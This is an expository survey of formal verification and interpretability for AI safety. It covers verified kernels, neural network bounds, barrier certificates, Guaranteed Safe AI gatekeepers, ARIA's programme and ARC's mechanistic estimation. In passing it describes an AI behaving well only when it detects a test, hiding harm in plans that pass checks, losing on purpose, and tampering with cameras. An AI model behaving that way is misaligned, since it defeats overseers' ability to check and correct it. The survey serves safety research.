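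People supplied the specifications in those tests, but most programmers start from a vague bug report. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) pairs 500 real issues from open-source Python projects with formal specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided and 95.1% when given a correct specification. It did no better than unaided when it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that specification, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

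In one of these issues, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The correct specification requires that every point lies inside the plot's bounding box and that each side of the box touches at least one point. Without the second condition, a box that is much too large would pass. The model's specifications usually failed in this way, by constraining only part of the required behaviour. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The proofs apply only to a translation of each fix into a language the verifier accepts, and auditors could test but not prove that the translation matches the Python.

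Experts who write the specifications themselves can now get much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. Its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 per line of kernel code, and the project took 102 days from the first idea. AI agents helped write the proofs, and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them, so nobody had to read them. But the two researchers laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

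The proof implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can reply only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. For this to hold, the kernel has to manage memory, interrupts, several processor cores and sudden power failures correctly. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor. It also showed that Kaashoek and Zeldovich were wrong to assume that a core running a user's program is always awake, because one instruction lets the program put the core to sleep.

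The theorem rules out wrong replies but doesn't guarantee a reply, so a machine that never replied would satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out data leaks from one process to another, and it depends on the hardware model being correct.

For AI safety, the most useful part of the proof covers unverified programs. It shows that no instruction a user's program could execute can corrupt the kernel, even if a hostile AI wrote the program. Verified software can therefore confine an AI without anyone understanding how the AI works, but it can't make the AI's output true or wise. A sandboxed program in xv6 can still print any text, including falsehoods that a person might believe.

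### Neural networks

A neural network is a long formula, and a typical verification condition for one is that for every input in some region, the output stays within certain limits. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the specification is that f is always below 1.5.

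The simplest verifiers use interval bounds, which track only the range of each quantity. Here x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1, so their ReLUs each lie between 0 and 1. Adding those two ranges puts f between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove that f is below 1.5. The ranges omit the relationship between the two differences, which are opposites and so can't both be positive.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers this fact. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first is 0 and the second is at most 1. So f is at most 1 in both cases, and the specification holds.

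In this example a better bound makes the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using the line for both terms gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel. Practical verifiers combine the two methods. They use straight lines to keep the bounds tight, and split into cases where the lines are too loose.

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. A well-known set of test networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLUs per network, so each network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a verifier settle huge numbers of cases at once, and a search can look for the case splits that help most.

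Newer tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove local robustness, which guarantees that no sufficiently small change to a particular image alters the label the classifier gives it. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or other images.

No proof of this kind is widely known for a frontier language model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers may not apply to the network as it actually runs. Steve Omohundro, a prominent advocate of formal methods for AI safety, agrees that bounding the behaviour of transformers, the networks behind language models, is unlikely to be practical. Some researchers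 hope to shorten such proofs by first working out how the network computes its outputs.

A faster verifier would still need a specification. A formula can define the set of all images within a given distance of a particular image, but there is no formula for the set of requests that would help someone build a weapon, or for the set of honest answers.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

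Many networks control something, and their developers care about what happens over thousands of steps. Suppose a network sets the heater in a room once a minute. T is the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, the surroundings are at 20, and the heater adds h degrees, with h between 0 and 1. A minute later the temperature is

T′ = T + 0.1 × (20 − T) + h = 0.9T + 2 + h

The room starts at 25 degrees or less and must never exceed 35. Checking one minute after another would never end. A barrier certificate settles the question for all time. It is a function B with three properties:

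- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after the next step.

A system that starts with B ≤ 0 can therefore never reach an unsafe state. A first guess of B = T − 26 lacks the third property, because a room at 26 degrees with the heater on full goes to 26.4. A higher barrier may work, such as B = T − 30. If T is at most 30, then T′ is at most 27 + 2 + 1 = 30, so this barrier has the third property. It also has the other two, so the room never gets above 30 degrees. This is true for any network as long as h stays between 0 and 1, which a simple limit on the heater can ensure.

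A Lyapunov function shows that a system converges to a target state. The function is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. With the heater off, (T − 20)² is a Lyapunov function for the room. Every minute, the difference between the room's temperature T and the surrounding temperature of 20 shrinks to 0.9 of its size, so the square shrinks to 0.81 of its size. The room's temperature therefore approaches 20 from any starting point.

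A person can guess these functions for one room, but not for a power grid. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes training neural networks as certificates where writing one by hand is hopeless. The system that searches for certificates only needs to be able to propose functions for one machine, provided that a checker tests each proposal and returns a counterexample when it fails. If the certificate is a neural network, the checker has to prove inequalities about it, which again requires bounds and case splits, but this network can be far smaller than the AI whose behaviour is in question.

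People still have to supply the equation, and it can be wrong even when the certificate contains no mistake. If a heatwave raises the surroundings to 30 degrees, the equation no longer describes the room, which passes 35 within seven minutes if it starts at 30 with the heater on full.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to powerful AI in general. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, like the equation for the room. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, like the limit of 35 degrees, and should ideally come from collective deliberation. The verifier provides an auditable guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world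 model.

The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | causal models that human experts have fully audited | none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | none | hand-written rules for limited properties | everything humans might want, in all contexts |
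| Verifier | no quantitative guarantee | a method that would cover every input if it ran forever | a sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier near the top of their scale. They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures and a deceptive AI could behave well whenever it detects a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

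The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, describes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI submits a solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes little computation, so the gatekeeper can be simple even if the AI is complex.

The paper's examples include an AI that translates C code into Rust and a "climate agent" that proposes geoengineering and verifies that it would stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. For the translator, the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and possible attacks. The climate agent would need a trustworthy model of the climate and of the life that depends on it. Existing methods are much closer to handling the translator than the climate agent.

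### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed this approach with £59 million. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to build a gatekeeper AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The programme's first thesis, from early 2024, also expressed the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

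In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research that would give AI systems the skills this work requires, and moved the money to tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of these skills would probably arrive without the agency's help. ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that the programme had counted on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which had turned out to be false.

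Ammann, who took over as director, published the second thesis in May 2026. Ammann no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers and aims to make society more resilient instead. The tools include a common language for models, specifications and certificates, and a database that can require a valid proof before accepting a new entry. Other teams work on how people can audit specifications and how those affected should decide which risks are acceptable. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

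The applications now centre on cybersecurity. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* call invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter.

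ARIA funds 15 smaller projects outside the main programme, with budgets of up to £500,000 each. They include Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda and Dovetail Research, the project of Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in the 2025 natural latents proof.

The programme has moved from physical systems, where guarantees are hardest, to software, where they already work. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of regulation, not to a finding that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. Ammann still intends to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme's next results will provide little evidence about whether the more ambitious plan can work.

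### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in its software wouldn't make the landing system fail. The proof covered only the code, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so even a perfect proof wouldn't address the other 80%. Dickson also points out that, despite enormous investment, self-driving cars still come with no proof that they won't crash.

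Proponents reply that a world model can be inexact. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann argues that it must include everything that could happen, but can also include much that couldn't. In the heater example, the developers can assume only that the surroundings never exceed 24 degrees, instead of forecasting the weather. A barrier at 34 then works, because 0.9 × 34 + 2.4 + 1 = 34. They don't need the exact starting temperature either, which weakens another of Dickson's objections, that nobody could collect enough data about the starting state of the world. But the surroundings must actually stay within the assumed limit, and a more cautious limit makes proofs harder to find. If the surroundings can exceed 25 degrees, the heater really can push the room past 35, and no certificate will exist.

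The two sides applied their arguments to synthetic DNA. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a cautious test could instead check whether any of the virus's proteins might let it into a human cell, and reject the sequence if so, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. That test would avoid simulating the body, but it would miss one of the dangers Dickson lists, DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells, because such DNA needs no viral protein to get in.

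Omohundro would leave biology out of the proof. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is far more plausible, but it relies on the board's unproven judgement of which sequences are harmless.

"Harm" raises the same difficulty more generally. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on many facts. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A rough substitute for harm could also fail once a capable AI optimizes against it. The paper's best answer is to specify safety for a whole system in a particular setting. For example, engineers can define a collision even if they can't define when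 a car's camera software has recognised a pedestrian correctly.

Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper doesn't rely on one, since its specifications can themselves contain probabilities. The paper even shows how doubt about the world model carries over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

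(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. At one step a minute, the guarantee is useful for only a few hours. The true risk may be much lower, but the proof can't show that. Ammann's remedy is to verify short periods, monitor whether the world still matches the model, and hand control to a simpler backup system when it doesn't. The AI's plan then only has to be proved safe until the backup can take over.

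One critic, who had been offered coauthorship of the 2024 paper, commented that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the monitor checks the one assumption the proof depends on, but it does show that calling the whole arrangement "guaranteed" is misleading. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Proponents answer that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where others can dispute them.

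The two sides also disagree about how much AI can help. In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with models and specifications only when it was too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write both. So far the evidence favours Dickson's distinction. The xv6 proof shows how much proving a machine can now do, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a sound specification for little more than half of a set of ordinary software issues, which are far easier to specify than harm. The Claude result is weaker evidence about Ammann's proposal, in which a person works with the model and audits the result.

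Even a correct proof applies to a physical machine only if that machine matches the one modeled in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesizer matches the one in the proof and has no hidden wiring or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These are reasonable engineering answers, but the buyer then has to trust the hardware as well as the proof.

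A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes accepting a solution only with a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. Most economically valuable work doesn't have a unique answer, since a delivery schedule or a drug design usually has many acceptable versions. For such work, Ammann would allow the AI a limited choice. Picking one of 1,024 acceptable schedules, for example, would give it 10 bits of influence.

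Ammann sees a much narrower scope for the approach than the 2024 paper's examples suggest. She considers it suitable for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. It is also a way to contain a powerful AI and still get useful work out of it, without trying to change its goals. If it succeeded completely, developers could use an AI they had failed to align, but only for tasks whose results they could specify and check.

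The critic who had been offered coauthorship called the programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. ARIA's red-team trials could provide one for software, but the same critic thinks that better software security, though welcome, is not really an AI safety agenda. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that even a well-aligned model is dangerous if a hostile state can steal a copy and use it.

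## Circuit hypotheses and explanations of neural networks

A verifier can bound a network's outputs without knowing how the network computes them, but this takes far too much computation for large networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, may offer a shorter way. Researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network with a recognisable function, and propose a circuit hypothesis about what that part computes and how. A correct hypothesis could help people predict the network's behaviour on inputs they haven't tried.

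Most circuit hypotheses consist of a diagram and a few paragraphs of English, which a computer can't check. Researchers can make them checkable in three ways. They can score how well the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour without the rest of the network. They can prove that the explanation implies a bound on the network's performance. Or they can use the explanation to estimate some quantity, and compare the result with an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

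In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for example, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, which gives every number a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. The researchers hypothesized that the weight grows exponentially with the size of the number and that the head copies whatever it gives weight to.

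In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. If the list is 63, 58, 58, 58, the 63 gets over 99% of the weight. If it is 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 gets only 53%, so mistakes are most likely when other numbers are just below the largest. The copying also fails for some numbers below about 7. This hardly matters, because all four numbers are below 7 in only one list in 7,000.

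### Scoring a circuit

To score a hypothesis, researchers ablate the parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out, for example by setting their outputs to zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. Gross and colleagues' hypothesis gives no role to a number's position in the list. When they removed the position-dependent part of the attention calculation, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part seems unimportant.

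For language models, a common score is the "loss recovered", which *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) defines as

Φ = 1 − (L_circuit − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

Each L is a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_circuit is the loss with only the circuit left in some layer, and L_zero is the loss with that layer's output set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 6.0, the circuit scores 90%. The score depends on the baseline, L_zero. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 12, the same circuit would have scored 96%.

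The paper uses this score on a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activity at many layers into one shared set of features. In a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature for every neuron and word fragment preserved 10% of the loss that the full set of features recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions between features raised this to 63%. Even with every feature kept, the score fell from above 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

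A score like this takes little compute, so a search can optimize it. But it is an average over data the researchers chose, so it doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues introduced the second method. Their theorems have the form "this network's average accuracy over all inputs is at least b". One way to prove such a theorem is to run the network on every possible list. For four numbers there are

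64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216

lists, and the result is the exact accuracy. This was the longest list for which they found brute force feasible. With ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ lists. At the other extreme, a proof that does no work can guarantee only an accuracy of at least 0%. A compact proof is one that gets a useful bound for little computation, and for that it has to exploit some knowledge of how the network works.

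Gross and colleagues' first shortcut relies on the fact that an attention head produces a weighted average. They replace each list with a set of simplified lists, which keep its largest number and its last one and fill the other places using at most one further number from the original. They proved that if the network is right on all these simplified lists, it is also right on the original. The number of cases then grows with 64³, or 262,144, instead of 64⁴.

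Shorter proofs rely on the whole hypothesis. Numbers well below the maximum get almost no attention weight, so a proof can group them and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Simplified lists ("cubic") | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Whole hypothesis ("sub-cubic") | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
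| The same, with cruder accounting of errors | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses about four million times less compute than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof cuts compute by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 more points. The last row differs from the one above it because its bound combines the worst cases of two parts of the network, even when no single input could cause both.

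Across 102 proof strategies, those that used more understanding of the network tended to produce shorter proofs. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter when the hypothesis matched the network more closely. Tightness can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a network, regardless of the method that produced it.

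The network performs equally well in every row of the table. The guarantee shrinks because the explanation omits small irregularities, and the proof has to assume that they reduce accuracy as much as possible. For example, the attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and their product is very close to a simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the four errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy bound became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a better theorem prover wouldn't help, because there would be no short proof for it to find.

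Errors grow faster in deeper networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof, one layer at a time. If εₗ is the error bound after layer l, then

εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ is the new error that the explanation introduces there. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1. The bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten.

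Previously, people had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task, so a general recipe is progress towards automation. So far, it has given meaningful bounds only for single layers of one type, not for a complete model.

### When several circuits fit

The main objection to all of this is that quite different circuits can score equally well on the same data. It is easy to build a case. Take a network with two paths, one carrying a signal a and the other a signal b, which outputs the larger of the two:

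f = a + ReLU(b − a)

In the test data, a and b are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Setting b to 0 removes the second path and makes the output a, which is always right. Removing the first path instead makes the output b, which is also always right. The two resulting circuits share no parts, and both get a perfect score, but on a new input with a = 0 and b = 1, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

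Requiring a proof is a stricter test. A proof that uses only the first path has to assume the worst about b. When a is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, but when a is 0, b might be 1 and make the output wrong. An explanation that covers only this path therefore proves an accuracy of only 50%, while one that covers both paths and the link between them proves 100%. By this test, the two circuits that tied for a perfect score are both correctly judged incomplete.

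Researchers have disagreed about how networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as reorderings of four or five objects. A 2023 study concluded that the networks use an algorithm called group composition via representations. A 2024 study of the same task and the same kind of model concluded that they use a different one, coset concentration. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a third explanation and converted the rival accounts into compact proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, which is a much better reason to prefer it than a researcher's impression of the plots.

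Two different explanations of how a network performs a task can both be correct. To add modulo a number, some networks place the numbers around a circle and add angles, as on a clock. Others use a different mechanism, nicknamed "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which both mechanisms appeared in one network, though its own aim is to find a single abstract algorithm behind the various circuits.

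The objection is therefore strong against scores and weaker against proofs. It still applies to proofs because two explanations could give equally good ones, and a theorem about average accuracy on one set of inputs doesn't cover others. In the example with two paths, even the complete explanation proves nothing about how often the network will be right when a and b differ.

### Estimates instead of proofs

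Worst-case reasoning often greatly overestimates error. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors of size 0.01. A proof must allow for the possibility that they all have the same sign, which gives a total error of 1. If their signs are effectively random, the total is usually about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggested that later work might accept guarantees about the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made this approach its whole research programme.

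The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). Mathematicians often believe things they can't prove, because they treat quantities as independent until they see a reason not to. The paper proposes studying this kind of reasoning on circuits made of logic gates, where the task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random input.

In the circuit (x AND y) OR (x AND z), each AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If the two gates were independent, at least one would output 1 with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 0.44. The true probability is 3/8, or 0.375, because x has to be 1 and so does at least one of y and z. The estimate is too high because both gates take x as an input. If an explanation includes this fact, the estimator can use it to correct the estimate.

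ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate because it is derived from the system's structure, not from examples of its behaviour. The explanations don't have to make sense to people. ARC expects them to be written in a formal language and to be as large as the network.

Rare disasters are the main reason to want such estimates. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of a report is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that chance from about three million samples, instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed otherwise.

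An estimate comes without a proof, so ARC needs another standard of quality. Since 2025 it has used sampling for this. Its "matching sampling principle" conjectures that for every kind of network there is an estimator, and for every trained network an explanation of roughly the network's own size, such that the estimator takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

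The right side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. An explanation could satisfy the inequality just by stating the answer, so the full version requires it to hold on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

The principle isn't quite a formal statement, because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic". ARC illustrates the word with an example in which an estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output, then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would now estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs and estimate it as 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless it had an explanation that covered the rest. Nobody could state the whole principle in Lean yet, but a computer can easily compare any particular estimator's errors with those of sampling.

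### The no-coincidence conjecture

This programme assumes that networks have explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a special case of this principle as a precise conjecture.

It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. P(C) is the property that C never turns a string whose last n bits are all 0 into a string whose last n bits are all 0. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, with two features:

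- For every C that has the property, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such outputs is 1,024. The chance of getting none, and so having the property, is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final ten zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and a short piece of advice can describe that structure.

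The statement looks odd because simpler versions failed. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could have tested for this by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

The conjecture allows V to wrongly accept a few circuits, which makes it much weaker. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) starts from a slightly weaker version, in which V only has to reject 99% of the random circuits that lack the property, and proves that with a plausible extra assumption, this version implies much stronger ones.

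As of late 2026 the conjecture appears to be open. ARC suspects that if it is true, it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In that case, no theorem prover working from those axioms could settle it. Search could still test a particular candidate for V, which would fail if the search kept finding advice that made it accept ordinary random circuits. ARC would want to know if the conjecture is false, since this might lead it to give up on explaining neural networks, in its sense of "explaining", and change direction.

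### How far the estimates have got

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks meant as test cases. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
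| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges and applies a simple linear rule in each. In four wedges, the rule always gives the right answer. In the other two, it compares the two input numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when they are almost equal. This gives an estimated error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000, which is close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

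ARC also counts the bits of surprising fact that an explanation relies on. It considers a network fully understood if this count is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the network. The explanation here relies on about 40 bits, more than half of which come from those two nearly equal weights.

Checking wedge by wedge doesn't work for bigger networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest with one recent number left out. It used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, or derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling can.

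Several readers attempted the challenge. One found a formula that closely describes four of the neurons, and another described how the network encodes positions as a spiral. ARC asked the second reader to turn this description into an estimate of accuracy, deriving the correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. A third person claimed to have computed the exact accuracy from the weights, but kept the code private.

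ARC has done better with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, its researchers and collaborators estimated the average output of networks with random weights. For a single neuron, the average can be calculated without sampling. If z has a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 draws to get within about 0.001 of that. For a whole network, the algorithm passes a summary of the probability distribution from layer to layer. The summary starts with the means, then adds the variances and correlations, then more complicated relationships.

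The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. But it was often slower than sampling on ordinary hardware because nobody had optimized the code. A more basic limit is that it relies on random weights. Training creates patterns that the summaries leave out, and an explanation would have to identify which ones to track. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that further work could make training much more efficient where rare events dominate the loss.

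### Matolcsi's obstacles and Christiano's return

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. He then described the obstacles to that agenda in a series of posts, which ARC introduced on its blog.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to accept that continuation as given. But an explanation that may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given is useless for alignment, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to allow.

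A search rewarded for finding better explanations might also spend its effort on ideas the model doesn't use. For example, a model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. The search might use up its compute deriving Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and miss a deceptive plan that the model does have. Models also use tools, websites and people, so a full explanation of their success would have to cover those too. People usually explain other agents by their goals. A shopper, for example, expects full shelves because it is the staff's job to fill them. "The AI guards the diamond because that is its goal" is the same kind of explanation, but it would fit an AI that tampers with the cameras equally well.

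ARC now takes a bolder position than the one Matolcsi criticised. It thinks that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about outside data have to be taken as given. In chess, for example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen lowers a model's chance of winning, more accurately than by using the same amount of computation to play games. ARC would learn the outside facts separately and prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model. This answers the objection in outline, but ARC hasn't tested it, and it makes the programme more ambitious.

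In 2026 Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. The plan is to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train on those predictions.

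The approach assumes that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano considers very likely, and that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. His evidence for the second assumption is that mathematicians who discovered surprising facts by hand have usually managed to explain them by hand, so gradient descent, the method that trains networks, might also be able to explain them. He gives this assumption less than even odds, which seems right given how hard it has been to explain a network with only 432 parameters.

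Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically and answering questions that sampling can't. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks the work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In the discussion below the post, ARC conceded that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

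Success would produce probability estimates about a model's behavior, not a readable account of its motives. If a chess model sometimes loses on purpose, the estimator would give it a lower chance of winning in exactly those games, without describing the losses as deliberate. Similarly, a developer could estimate the probability that a thorough investigation of some action would find something terrible, and watch for a sharp increase. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether several explanations fit, as long as they all lead to accurate answers to the questions developers ask.

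### Program search for explanations

Little work has used program search to explain neural networks, although the task seems well suited to it: candidates would be readable programs, scored by how well they agree with the network. Gross and colleagues cite a project by Michaud and colleagues that automatically synthesized programs from recurrent networks with a two-dimensional internal state. Those networks are far smaller than even the transformers Gross and colleagues studied. No evolved program is widely known to have explained a network of practical interest.

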